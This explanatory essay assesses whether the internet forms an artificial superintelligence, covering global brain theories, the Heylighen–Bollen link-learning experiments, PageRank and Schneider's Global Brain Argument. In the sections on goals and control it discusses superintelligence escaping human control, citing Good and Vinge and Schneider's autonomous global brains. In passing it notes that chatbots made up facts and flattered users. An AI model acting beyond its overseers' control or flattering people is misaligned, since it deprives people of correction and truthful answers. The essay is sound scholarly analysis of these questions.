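# Whether the internet counts as an artificial superintelligence

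## The claim, its versions and its six premises

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most writers picture it as a program, or a family of programs, that a laboratory will one day build. A smaller group holds that the computers, firms and users connected by the internet already form a thinking system that is more capable than any person and that nobody controls. The Microsoft economist E. Glen Weyl said in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Sceptics reply that this is a metaphor, or that a network lacks both the unity and the aims of an agent. The two sides often argue about different things, because "the internet" can mean at least four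 things in this debate, and "superintelligence" combines claims that can be true or false separately.

### What the internet consists of

The internet is a network of networks. Phones, laptops and servers connect to a local network in a home, office or data centre, and telecommunications companies join these local networks with optical fibre, undersea cable and radio links. To send a photograph, a computer cuts the file into small blocks of data called packets and puts the receiver's numerical address on each one. Specialised computers called routers each look up the address in a table and forward the packet to a neighbour on the way to the destination, so no single machine plans the whole route. If a router breaks down, its neighbours send the traffic another way. The receiving computer puts the packets back in order, and the sender resends any that went missing. Shared rules called protocols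 govern each step.

Nearly everything that people see online comes from software on the computers at the ends of these routes. The World Wide Web, a vast set of linked pages, is one example. Search engines, shops, banks, forums and AI chatbots are others. The routers carry data for all of them regardless of what the data mean.

### Four things that people call intelligent

The narrowest candidate is the packet network, which includes the cables, routers and protocols but not the people and software that use them. It regulates itself to some extent. For instance, computers send data more slowly when packets go missing, which eases congestion without anyone directing it.

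Most people who make the claim mean the larger human-machine network, which is the packet network together with its websites, software, firms and users. The usual name for this is the "global brain", which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, written by a group of systems theorists, defines as the intelligent network that all people form together with their computers and communication links. It does for humanity what a nervous system does for an animal. For example, a programmer posts a baffling error message on a forum and a stranger answers. For years afterwards, search engines bring other people with the same error to that answer. Two people, a website and a ranking algorithm all help solve the problem, and it would be odd to credit any one of them with all of it.

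The third candidate is smaller and has one or more owners. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "megasystem" for many linked AI services that work as one system, within one company or across several. Her example, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), is an "Alphabet Global Brain", which would exist if the services of Google's parent company kept integrating and growing more intelligent.

The newest candidate is the agent population, meaning the AI programs that act on the internet for users or firms and deal with one another there. One company's purchasing program haggling with another's sales program would be a small part of this population.

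Evidence for one candidate often doesn't support another. The quality of Wikipedia supports the case for the human-machine network but is irrelevant to routers. Packet routing has no central planner, but that doesn't apply to Alphabet, which has a board and a chief executive. Arguments for an internet superintelligence sometimes combine the human-machine network's breadth of knowledge, the packet network's lack of central direction and the AI services' artificiality, as if a single system had all three.

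### Emergence, complex adaptive systems and superintelligence

A property is emergent when a whole has it but its parts on their own do not. Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. A whole's behaviour is weakly emergent when it follows from the rules for its parts but is unexpected given those rules. An everyday example is a traffic jam that forms without an accident. Each driver brakes when the car in front slows down, and this produces a jam that moves backwards along the road even though the cars in it only move forwards. This is hard to guess from the braking rule, but a computer simulation of each driver will reproduce it.

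Strong emergence is behaviour or a property that no one could deduce from the parts and their rules, even with complete knowledge of both and unlimited ability to calculate. Every proposed example is disputed. The usual candidate is conscious experience, such as the smell of coffee. Some philosophers hold that a complete description of the brain's cells would still leave out what it is like to smell coffee, and others deny it.

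The claim about the internet requires only weak emergence. Objecting that the internet is "just protocols and people" therefore does not refute it, because a weakly emergent mind would also be just protocols and people. But emergence is common and does not by itself imply intelligence, since a traffic jam is also emergent and is not intelligent.

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings without central direction. In a large city's food supply, for example, farmers, hauliers, wholesalers and shopkeepers each respond to prices and shortages nearby, and bread is on the shelves in the morning although no office plans it. Schneider makes being a complex adaptive system one of her conditions for a global brain. The condition is modest, since ant colonies and stock markets also meet it.

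This discussion starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic but fails the definition, which requires breadth as much as a wide margin, because it can do nothing else. The nearest everyday comparison is between an adult and a toddler, since the adult is better at almost anything the two might attempt. Bostrom also allows for a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects.

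An older definition instead compares a machine with one person at a time. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. By this standard, an organisation can look superhuman rather easily, at least in its own line of work. A large engineering firm, for example, already designs aircraft better than any single engineer.

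### From Wells to Kelly

The phrase "world brain" comes from the novelist H. G. Wells, who used it for a organised institution. In the lectures and essays of *World Brain* (1938), he complained that the knowledge needed to run the world existed only in scattered pieces. He cited the makers of the 1919 peace settlement, who had used a tiny fraction of the political and economic wisdom then available. He proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia, with a directorate and specialised editors, that would correspond continually with every university and research institute and send out a standard set of volumes under constant revision. Parts of the plan resemble the web. Wells thought the organisation might take "the form of a network", centralised mentally but perhaps not physically, and he expected students anywhere to read exact copies of any book by microfilm projector. But he wanted the world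 brain to give human affairs the direction they lacked, and it could not have done so if nobody controlled it.

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, framed the idea in terms of evolution rather than institutions. His book *The Awakening Earth* (1982), also published as *The Global Brain* (1983), argued that humanity might come to function as a single social superorganism, as cells do in a body. In a later version of his chapter *Towards a Global Brain*, Russell compares people to nerve cells and says there are very roughly as many people on the planet as nerve cells in a brain. An embryo's brain first multiplies its cells and then connects them. Russell sees the same pattern in humanity, whose population exploded and is now growing more slowly while telecommunications connect people. An earlier revision, *The Global Brain and the Evolution of the WWW*,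 reports a consultant's estimate that the telephone network of 1975 was as complex as a pea-sized piece of brain, and a projection that the network could equal the whole brain by 2000.

The arithmetic does not hold up well. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen points out in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his history of the idea, that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons than 10 billion. He is sympathetic to the general idea but calls the numerical argument a coarse analogy. Even a perfect match would show little, because the number of parts does not determine what they do together.

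In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity; very close links between people and computers; and biological improvement of the brain. Networks take up only one line of the list, but Vinge returned to them when he recommended projects for amplifying human intelligence. He thought the worldwide internet was progressing fastest of these and might get there first. As evidence, he noted that system administrators could cope with machines too complex for any one of them only because they could ask each other questions on Usenet, the discussion network of the day. This is good evidence that a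 network can make people more capable, which is all Vinge used it to show, but much weaker evidence that the network itself might wake up.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, has worked on the question longest. Elon University records a passage from his 1994 book *Out of Control* about a "global mind" that unites telephones and human brains. In 2005 a newspaper introduced his article *Unto us the Machine is born* by forecasting that a global artificial consciousness would end the internet as people knew it by 2015, but there was no sign of one by then.

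His most careful attempt is a 2008 essay, *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*. In it, Kelly proposed that all the computing devices online form "the One Machine", and he divided this into four increasingly strong claims: that people have manufactured a superorganism, that it is autonomous, that it is smart, and that it is conscious. He suspected that the One Machine had passed the first two stages and was entering the third. As evidence of autonomy, he cited traffic statistics. Telephone calls in the old voice network followed a simple random pattern, while internet traffic comes in bursts at every scale, which can be a sign of internal feedback. As evidence of smartness, he pointed to Google, which had learned to spell by observing people who could, and to the big cloud companies, which sought out cheap energy, clever staff and money as a resourceful animal would.

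The traffic statistics show feedback, but even a thermostat has feedback. Google builds power plants because its managers decide to, so the animal-like behaviour is better evidence about a company than about the network as a whole. Kelly also mentioned a survey of some 300 million packets in which about 5% of the malformed ones had no known origin. He wondered whether such a packet might be a signal produced by the network itself, but a packet malformed by an untraced bug would look the same.

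By 2011 he was more cautious. In *The Search for Internet Intelligence* (2011), a post on his blog The Technium, he recalled his rough calculation that the web's links and transistors equalled the brain's synapses and neurons in complexity, but wrote that complexity alone does not make a mind. The internet might be a "mega-toaster", an enormous mechanical process with nothing surprising in it. He thought it unlikely that an internet intelligence existed at that time, but he and the neuroscientist David Eagleman called for a search modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. One obstacle was that the internet is full of human messages and looks lifelike everywhere, whereas radio astronomers can treat any lifelike pattern as significant because the sky is otherwise dead. Another was that nobody had a definition of intelligence good enough to recognise an internet intelligence.

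Kelly's candidate also changed. In 2008 he counted every online device as part of the One Machine, and people contributed to it from their keyboards. In a later talk, which the Long Now Foundation's *Technium Unbound* summarises, he counted six billion human minds among its components. If those minds are included, the system plainly thinks, but it is harder to say what the machine adds.

### The six premises

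The full claim, that the internet is an artificial superintelligence of the kind people worry about, takes six premises:

1. The network processes information in ways that amount to cognition.
2. Its parts form one system.
3. That system greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains.
4. It pursues goals of its own.
5. No one controls it, and it evolves by itself.
6. It is artificial.

Cognition has to mean more than storing and transporting information, or a library that mails out its books would count as cognitive. The natural tests are learning, drawing inferences and solving problems. Applying them faces Kelly's first obstacle, because anyone who finds problem-solving on the internet still has to work out how much of it the users did.

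Schneider thinks that a global brain is likely to exist soon if it does not already, but describes today's internet as "a hodgepodge of fairly unintegrated programs". Cognition may not require unity, however. The entrepreneur Nova Spivack, whose ideas Kelly relays in *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, observes that crowds do intelligent things with no unified identity or purpose. If that is right, a network could think as a crowd does and still fail the premises about being one system and having goals.

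On outperformance, Vinge suspected that a mind needs more than speed to be superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He was writing about single minds, but the same doubt applies to a network that adds more minds of the same kind.

Even believers disagree about the premise about goals. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects it, holding that a global brain's goals are those of the people in it, much as a market's output follows what customers want. Kelly looked for goals in 2008 and treated the net's gathering of energy and money as a sign of animal cunning. In 2011 he doubted that sign, arguing that the net was not shaped by ancestors struggling to survive and that an intelligent internet might not mind being turned off.

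The same FAQ states that no person, organisation or computer controls the global brain, and later that all the people in it control it. The two statements are compatible, because a system can lack a single controller without being beyond control. A market, for example, has no boss, but governments can tax and regulate it, and it would cease if everyone stopped trading. The worry about superintelligence concerns systems that are beyond control.

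Kelly's 2008 essay rejects the premise of artificiality, describing the One Machine's intelligence as a hybrid and "not artificial", because it comes from billions of humans. If most of the thinking on the internet is human, the network might count as a superintelligence but not an artificial one. The objection is strongest against the human-machine network and much weaker against an agent population, whose members are programs.

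Bostrom's definition uses only part of the list. "An intellect" requires cognition and, on a natural reading, a single system rather than a collection of them. The rest of the wording requires outperforming humans in nearly all domains. Adding "artificial" brings in the last premise. The definition includes neither goals nor freedom from control, so a vast question-answering service that had no goals and that its owner could switch off at will might still be a superintelligence.

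The usual picture of a dangerous superintelligence also needs those two missing premises. A capable system with its own goals is much less alarming if someone can reliably stop or correct it. A capable system that has no goals and that nobody controls can do great harm, as a market crash can, but it will not plan around the people trying to contain it. Good stated the need for control in 1965, when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge, who quotes him, thought this condition hopeless because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His argument has some force for a separate machine, but it is weaker for a network whose components include the people who are supposed to lose control of it.

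None of the six premises mentions consciousness, which is a separate question from intelligence. In this debate, intelligence is about what a system can do, and consciousness is about whether there is anything it is like to be that system. A chess program can beat every human player, but nobody supposes that it feels anything. A mouse very probably feels pain but is not superintelligent. Kelly distinguishes the two in his 2008 essay, where a conscious superorganism is a stage beyond a smart one, and the global brain theorists give consciousness its own entry in their FAQ. Talk of the internet "waking up" conflates them. An internet that was not conscious could still satisfy all six premises, and proof that it was conscious would not establish any of the claims about its performance, goals or control.

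## How the network is said to think

Francis Heylighen and his colleagues in Brussels have made the most developed case for the first premise, that the network's processing amounts to cognition. In Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of the earlier proposals he had read was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to supply the missing mechanism and tested part of it on the public.

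Heylighen and Bollen did not think that the web of their day was already a brain. *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) likened it to a huge external memory that gained knowledge only when a person added a page or a link. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) noted that a brain acts on what it knows, perceives the effect and corrects itself. The web lacked this loop and, in the paper's words, "evolves, but does not adapt". Their model is a design for a brain-like web, so it supports the first premise only if the design works and something online resembles it.

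### Traces in a shared medium

The design starts from stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen gives the example of an animal that flattens the tall grass as it crosses a field. Other animals follow because the path is easier to walk, and they flatten the grass further. Eventually a network of paths joins the feeding grounds to the watering holes, although no animal planned it or needed to know that the others existed. Ants do the same with scent. The more often they find food along a trail, the more scent they leave on it and the more ants it attracts.

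Heylighen calls this quantitative stigmergy, because the traces rank options that already exist. He contrasts it with qualitative stigmergy, in which a trace makes something new possible. For instance, when a wasp adds cells to a half-built nest, the new shape prompts the next wasp to add more. Wikipedia grows similarly when a reader notices a gap in an article and fills it.

While a trail network is young, it is natural to say that the animals shape it. Once it is mature, each animal adds almost nothing to it, and the trails largely determine where the animals go. Heylighen thinks it is then simpler to describe the medium as directing the animals. He calls the medium a "mediator" at this stage, and compares an ant colony's trails to an external memory. This is a fair description of influence, but a motorway also determines where drivers go without thinking. His claim that the medium thinks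 therefore depends on the traces doing some of the learning and inference.

### How links learn from use

His account of learning borrows from the brain. According to a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when the cells are active at nearly the same time. Bollen and Heylighen replaced nerve cells with web pages and activity with visits. Every link gets a number for its strength, and each page lists its strongest links first. Three rules then change the numbers as people browse:

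- **Frequency:** when a user goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Symmetry:** the same click adds 0.3 to the reverse link, from B to A.
- **Transitivity:** when a user goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5, even if no such link existed.

Suppose a gardening site has a page about tomatoes (A), a page about blight (B) and a page about fungicides (C). Its author has linked A to B and B to C, and each link starts with a strength of 1. Ten gardeners click from tomatoes to blight to fungicides. The tomato page now shows a link to fungicides that the author did not make. Of the next ten visitors to that page, nine click on the new link, one clicks on the link to blight, and all ten then leave.

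| Link | At the start | After ten trips from A to B to C | After ten more visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| B to C | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| B to A | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |
| C to B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A to C | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

The shortcut from tomatoes to fungicides begins in second place and overtakes the original link. If it had been useless, later visitors would have ignored it, and it would have stayed at 5 while the link to blight climbed. Symmetry and transitivity introduce links, and frequency selects among them. Bollen and Heylighen modelled this on variation and selection in evolution. The rules never lower a link's score, so a link can decline only relative to the others on its page.

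Together the rules can produce links that no single rule would. Suppose readers of a page about coughs and readers of a page about fevers both tend to click on a page about flu. Symmetry gradually creates a link from flu back to fever. A reader can then go from coughs to flu to fever, and transitivity creates a link from coughs to fever. The computer needs to store only a reader's last two steps, but repeated shortcuts can join pages that were once many clicks apart.

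### The experiments of 1995

Bollen and Heylighen tried the rules on a small web of words. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the experiment ran twice for a few weeks during 1995. They took the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts and made a page for each. Every possible link between pages started with a tiny random strength, so the first lists of links were meaningless. A visitor arrived at a random noun, saw its ten strongest links and chose the word most closely associated with that noun. The server updated the strengths immediately and reordered the list for the next visitor.

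More than 600 people took part in each run, making about ten clicks each on average, or some 6,000 in total. The page for "mind" at first offered words such as "table", "order" and "party". After 600 clicks across the whole network, "thought" and "idea" were at the top of its list, and after 4,200 the top five were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education". About 2,500 clicks were enough to give most of the network a sensible structure, although it had more than 22,000 possible links.

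Related words also formed groups, although the rules deal only with single links. In the second run, Bollen and Heylighen found nine groups, including one with "authority", "control", "power" and "influence" and another with words about time, such as "century", "evening" and "week". A few words were oddly placed, such as "side" among the words about thinking. At least six of the 20 strongest links had gained strength from the symmetry and transitivity rules before people began to choose them regularly.

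One weakness of the experiment was that popular words attracted more visitors, which strengthened the links leading to them and attracted still more visitors. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster of related words, so visitors rarely strengthened the links on pages outside it. The second run added the symmetry rule, which gave people ways out of the cluster and made the traffic more even. Visitors also tended to choose from the top of the list and rarely asked for more words, so words that ranked high early could have stayed there permanently. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. The two runs began with different random link strengths and involved different people, but their groups of words overlapped by 76%. Bollen and Heylighen warned that two runs were not an adequate sample.

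*Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, by Bollen and Heylighen, describes a follow-up that replaced the people with a program that clicked according to a fixed map of word associations. The program trained 20 separate networks with 3,000 clicks each. The finished networks had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the map, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rules can therefore recover a pattern of associations from clicks alone. But the map came from the original experiments' data, so these figures don't measure how well the networks matched real people's associations.

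The word web learned in the modest sense that it acquired useful structure from experience. It learned that "mind" goes with "thought", which every participant already knew. The instructions asked people only to follow associations, not to look for anything, so the experiments didn't test whether a learning web helps its users find an answer faster, let alone whether it can find one they lack.

Bollen and Heylighen (1994) planned to move on to pages of text and then perhaps to a live website. Text is harder because a promising title can lead to a useless page, and the basic rules reward the click anyway. They considered rewarding a link only if the reader stayed on the page for a while, or asking readers for ratings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* describes a later refinement, in which the reward would depend on how interesting the user found both pages and would shrink with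 the time or number of steps between them. Both changes would add some of the error correction that the web lacked, but a person would still have to notice the error.

### Spreading activation

A memory that organises itself still does nothing until someone consults it. For the equivalent of thinking, Heylighen and Bollen turned to spreading activation, a model of recall in which one idea brings related ideas to mind. The procedure has four steps:

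1. Each page receives a starting value for its relevance to the question.
2. The page passes this activation along its links, and stronger links carry more of it.
3. A page that receives activation from several directions adds the amounts together.
4. The process repeats until it finds a good enough answer or the activation becomes too weak to continue.

Heylighen and Bollen imagine an owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss an article on why certain animals like to touch glass, because the article uses none of those words. Suppose each of the three words starts with an activation of 1, and the links from "dog" to "animal", "licking" to "touching" and "mirror" to "glass" have strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. If "animal", "touching" and "glass" each link to the article with a strength of 0.5, the article receives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25,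 a total of 0.75. It ranks above a page about dog grooming with a single link of 0.6 from "dog", because its three weaker activations add up to more than 0.6.

Small programs called software agents would spread activation across the web at large. At a fork, an agent would copy itself and divide its activation among the copies, and a minimum activation level would stop the copies from multiplying like a virus. Heylighen and Bollen thought these agents would be "wholly analogous" to thoughts moving through a brain's associations. They expected the agents to find the answer to practically any question that had been answered somewhere.

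In a proposed later stage called metarationality, the web would go beyond finding existing answers and form new concepts and rules. It might find that most of the recorded dogs that licked mirrors also had a particular nervous disease, and infer that mirror-licking was a symptom. It might also detect a contradiction in its knowledge and send the question to the person most likely to resolve it. The experiments with nouns did not test any of these abilities.

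### PageRank

The web as a whole never adopted the Brussels rules, which would have required changes to the protocol that browsers and servers use. Heylighen acknowledged a decade later that no one had implemented them on that scale. He pointed instead to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, as an existing example of quantitative stigmergy. People link to pages they find useful, and PageRank turns those links into a ranking that helps other people.

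The usual way to explain PageRank is to imagine someone who browses at random. Most of the time this person clicks on a random link on the current page, but sometimes they jump to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time they would spend on it in the long run:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, d is the probability of following a link, usually 0.85, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The sum covers every page q that links to p. Each page divides its importance equally among the pages it links to. Because every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

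Suppose the tomato page on the gardening site now links to both the blight and fungicide pages, the blight page links to the fungicide page, and the fungicide page links back to the tomato page. The scores settle at about 0.40 for fungicides, 0.39 for tomatoes and 0.21 for blight. The tomato and blight pages each have one incoming link, but the tomato page scores almost twice as much because its link comes from the fungicide page, which has the highest score and links to nothing else. The blight page's link comes from the tomato page, whose importance is split between blight and fungicides.

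No page's author decided on this ranking, and nobody could have worked it out from a single page. It is a useful judgement, and emergent in the weak sense. PageRank still differs from the Brussels model. It uses the links that people put in their pages and ignores readers' clicks. It leaves the web's links unchanged, and a single company computes the result from its own copy of the web. Links were most informative while people made them for their own reasons, before a high rank became worth money and website owners began to buy and trade them.

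### Goertzel's web mind

In 1996 the American mathematician Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, made a bolder proposal, the "WorldWideBrain". According to Heise, he described a massively parallel intelligence that would emerge from a worldwide community of intelligent agents on the web. Goertzel expected the internet to become a largely autonomous intelligent system within a decade or two. This mind would at first be separate from its users and later merge with them, whereas Heylighen's global brain does not exist apart from its users.

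The decade or two ended without a single autonomous mind of this kind. Goertzel was right that software would learn from people's online behaviour on an enormous scale, but most of that learning went into the ranking and recommendation models of a few companies, not where he and Heylighen had hoped. These companies record what people click on, watch and buy, and use the records to decide what to show next. Most links on the web still lead where their authors pointed them.

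Principia Cybernetica Web had considered something similar, and described Amazon's recommendations as a simpler and more static version of web learning. It said that a huge central database of links and browsing behaviour, like those kept by search engines, would avoid having to get millions of servers to agree on a standard. It expected such a database to be only a short-term solution because it fitted poorly with a distributed brain, but these databases have lasted.

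This history supports the claim that networked machines can learn from crowds, because recommendation models do so every day. It gives less support to the claim that the network itself learns, because an online shop's model of its customers doesn't pass what it has learned to a rival's search engine the way one region of a brain passes signals to another. Large language models have made it seem much more plausible than it did in 1996 that almost any question could be answered online, and they learned largely from text that people had put on the web. But each is a separate program that a company trained on a copy of that text. If one reasons well, the credit belongs first to the program and to the people who wrote the text.

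### The metaphor objection

Critics have long suspected that people who speak of a global brain have started to take a metaphor literally. People compared society to a body long before computers existed, often for their own ends. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen recalls the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who told the common people that the hands must not rebel against the other organs, or the whole body would perish. Even Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who insisted that society is an organism, did not extend the comparison to the mind. He wrote that an animal's feeling and thought are concentrated in one part of its body, whereas a society's are spread among all its members.

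Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thinks the metaphor does harm. In a column for Communications of the ACM, he argued that believers in an emergent internet intelligence pretend that online information comes from some supernatural dimension, when it comes from millions of people who upload their thoughts, pictures, links and votes, often anonymously, and accept that nobody will pay them. Lanier feared that the owners of the big computing services would benefit while musicians and journalists lost their livelihoods. He preferred hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson's 1960s proposal that users make tiny payments for access to one another's files.

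Lanier also wrote that people go to great lengths to make an algorithm seem smart, and sometimes make themselves stupider by doing so. He cited the flawed algorithms of the American credit and mortgage industries, which many people had trusted. If users adapt to a machine, a good result may reflect their effort rather than its intelligence. He concluded that we would never know whether a collective intelligence existed or whether "we have collectively become idiots".

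The argument about credit is strong against anyone who says the machines did the thinking. In the noun experiment, people supplied all the knowledge of which words belong together, and the rules supplied only bookkeeping and some good guesses. But the argument doesn't refute Heylighen, whose global brain includes the people. Saying that an orchestra played a symphony doesn't deny that the violinists did much of the work or should be paid. Lanier's worry about wages would be just as serious if a global brain existed.

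His argument about evidence is harder to answer in general, but it proves less than he concluded. A researcher can give the same people the same task with and without the learned links. If they do better with the learned links but not with random new ones, their willingness to indulge the machine doesn't explain the improvement.

Heylighen accepts and uses the word "metaphor", but goes beyond it by proposing concrete mechanisms that people can build and test. On this view, the web has to perform the same functions as a brain, such as strengthening the connections that prove useful and combining them to answer a question, but it need not look like a brain or have as many parts. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that routers are nothing like neurons, since an artificial heart can pump blood without looking much like a real one.

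The difficulty is that this function is so common. If cognition only requires frequent use to strengthen a path, then a lawn with a worn track is cognitive. Some theorists accept such conclusions. In *Cognitive Development of the Web*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) count a thermostat as a rudimentary cognitive agent because its response depends partly on its own state. The network easily meets a standard that low, but this lends little support to the claim that it is superintelligent. A higher standard would require a system to act, perceive the effect and correct what it knows, a loop that Bollen and Heylighen themselves found missing in 1996. Their rules record which links people chose, but people have to find out whether the choices were good.

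### What a good library would not do

A sceptic can argue instead that people do the thinking and the internet is a very good library. On either account, people with internet access solve problems they couldn't solve alone, and adding information makes them more capable, so neither fact is evidence that the network thinks.

A library whose books and catalogue never change doesn't get easier to use as more people visit it. On Heylighen's model, a network should, even if its contents and readers stay the same. Use alone should reduce the number of steps to an answer and create useful links that no author made. Separate crowds should also produce similar structures from random starting points. The noun experiments support the prediction about new links and give some support to the one about similar structures, but they didn't measure the number of steps to an answer.

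The model also predicts that pages few people visit will stay badly connected even when their contents are excellent, as happened to the nouns outside the main cluster. A fixed catalogue, by contrast, lists a neglected book just as it lists a famous one. Heylighen and his colleagues expected specialist communities to correct this problem by building up their own links, which is plausible for subjects that have such a community.

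But if the library had a librarian who watched what people borrow, moved related books together and put the popular ones near the door, it would share all of these successes and failures. The experiments can show whether a network adapts, but not whether it thinks or is only a well-run service that adapts to people who think.

A better test is whether the network can reach a true conclusion that was previously in no document and in nobody's head. Suppose it concluded, correctly, that mirror-licking in dogs was a symptom of a nervous disease, and nobody had known or written this before. That would be a discovery rather than the retrieval of stored information, but it would still matter which part of the network had made the inference. If one company's program had read all the veterinary reports and found the pattern, the discovery would be evidence about that program, and the rest of the internet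 would only have supplied the reports. Heylighen's model needs a case in which the conclusion came from the interaction of many people, pages and programs, and none of them had reached it alone.

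## Whether the parts form one system

A conclusion that many people, pages and programs reached together is the work of one thinker only if they form one system. Connection alone is not enough, since a telephone line connects two callers without making them one system. Assessing the second premise therefore requires a test that distinguishes a single system with many parts from separate systems that exchange messages. Philosophers have proposed several such tests, mostly for cases involving brains, notebooks and committees.

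### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The most detailed recent case for a system of this kind is the Global Brain Argument, which Schneider completed in January 2025 for the philosophy journal *Disputatio*. It has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system.
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain. It has an extensive, integrated presence on the internet worldwide, and it is a complex adaptive system that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
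3. People become nodes in this system by connecting to it.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people are part of a global brain.

Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" to cover both superintelligence and what she calls savant systems, which far exceed people in some respects and have serious deficits in others. She counts the chatbots of the time as savant systems because they could draft ten pages in seconds but also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. Her argument can therefore succeed even if nothing meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

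She defines a global brain, as a first approximation, as a hyperintelligent artificial system with five features:

1. It is a complex adaptive system.
2. It draws on a significant amount of internet content, such as Wikipedia, news sites and social media.
3. It has many of the human brain's kinds of cognitive and perceptual capacities, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition.
4. It includes nodes, which are concrete things such as data centres, sensors, cameras and human users.
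5. Either it makes decisions and pursues goals autonomously, or an organisation controls it.

The last feature separates two kinds of global brain. Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it frames and pursues its own goals. A single system can be both, for instance if a company usually controls it but some of its parts act on their own. The packet network fails this condition because it is neither kind, since no organisation runs all of it and it has no goals.

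Nodes also come in two kinds. A one-way node, or "u-node", only sends information, like a camera that films a beach. A two-way node, or "d-node", also receives feedback and responds to it. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is a two-way node, because the videos they linger on affect what the platform shows them next, which affects what they watch. Schneider discusses brain implants as a future way of connecting, but her argument doesn't depend on them, because she thinks many people are already two-way nodes through their phones.

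She accepts the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes, but finds it hard to tell whether the global brain premise is true today. If it isn't, she expects that, barring unforeseen circumstances, "it will be correct within the next five to ten years", which means between early 2030 and early 2035. Despite the argument's name, she does not claim that the whole internet is, or will become, one intelligence.

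She is uncertain partly because of secrecy. A government might combine the public services' data with its own sensors and supercomputers, producing what she calls a shadow megasystem, and outsiders could not measure how intelligent or integrated it was.

Another difficulty is that none of the five features specifies how closely the parts must work together. Schneider does describe integration inside a large technology company. Each service has its own function, but the services work together fairly smoothly, share databases and language models, and adapt to one another through feedback, while the company makes the main decisions about their development. Her chief example is Alphabet, and she puts Google's share of search at about 92%. She says the integration could be measured but does not try to measure it.

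Without such a measure, the fourth premise is open to challenge. Two tennis players are in a tight feedback loop, each changing what the other does several times a minute, but neither is part of the other. Both are part of a match, which is a single event but not a single thinker. If a person is a two-way node, the person and the system affect each other, but it takes a further argument to show that the person is part of the system.

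### The network identification problem

Schneider also thinks that even specialists will find it hard to tell where such a system begins and ends, a difficulty she calls the network identification problem. A single app can serve several AI networks, each of which uses its data differently, so the networks overlap. For example, a weather app that sends its users' locations to a map company, an advertiser and an insurer would be part of three systems.

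Systems can overlap and still have knowable boundaries. Two bus routes can share a stop, for example, but anyone can find out where each route ends because the bus company publishes a list of stops. No one publishes such a list for AI services, and some of the organisations or programs involved may be hidden. People can therefore be two-way nodes in a system without knowing what it is, or in several without knowing how many.

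If nobody can find a system's boundary, believers can't identify the system, and sceptics can't show that it doesn't exist. But not knowing the boundary isn't evidence that there is a system, so believers still need a reason to group these components together rather than some others.

### The extended mind

One such reason comes from a debate about where a person's mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which the player must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers reasoned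 that everyone would call this rotation part of thinking if it happened in the head, so it should also count as thinking when it happens on a screen.

Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They pointed to four features of Otto's case:

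- He rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They were less sure that the last feature was necessary. They also thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They wrote this in 1998, and the description fits far more people now.

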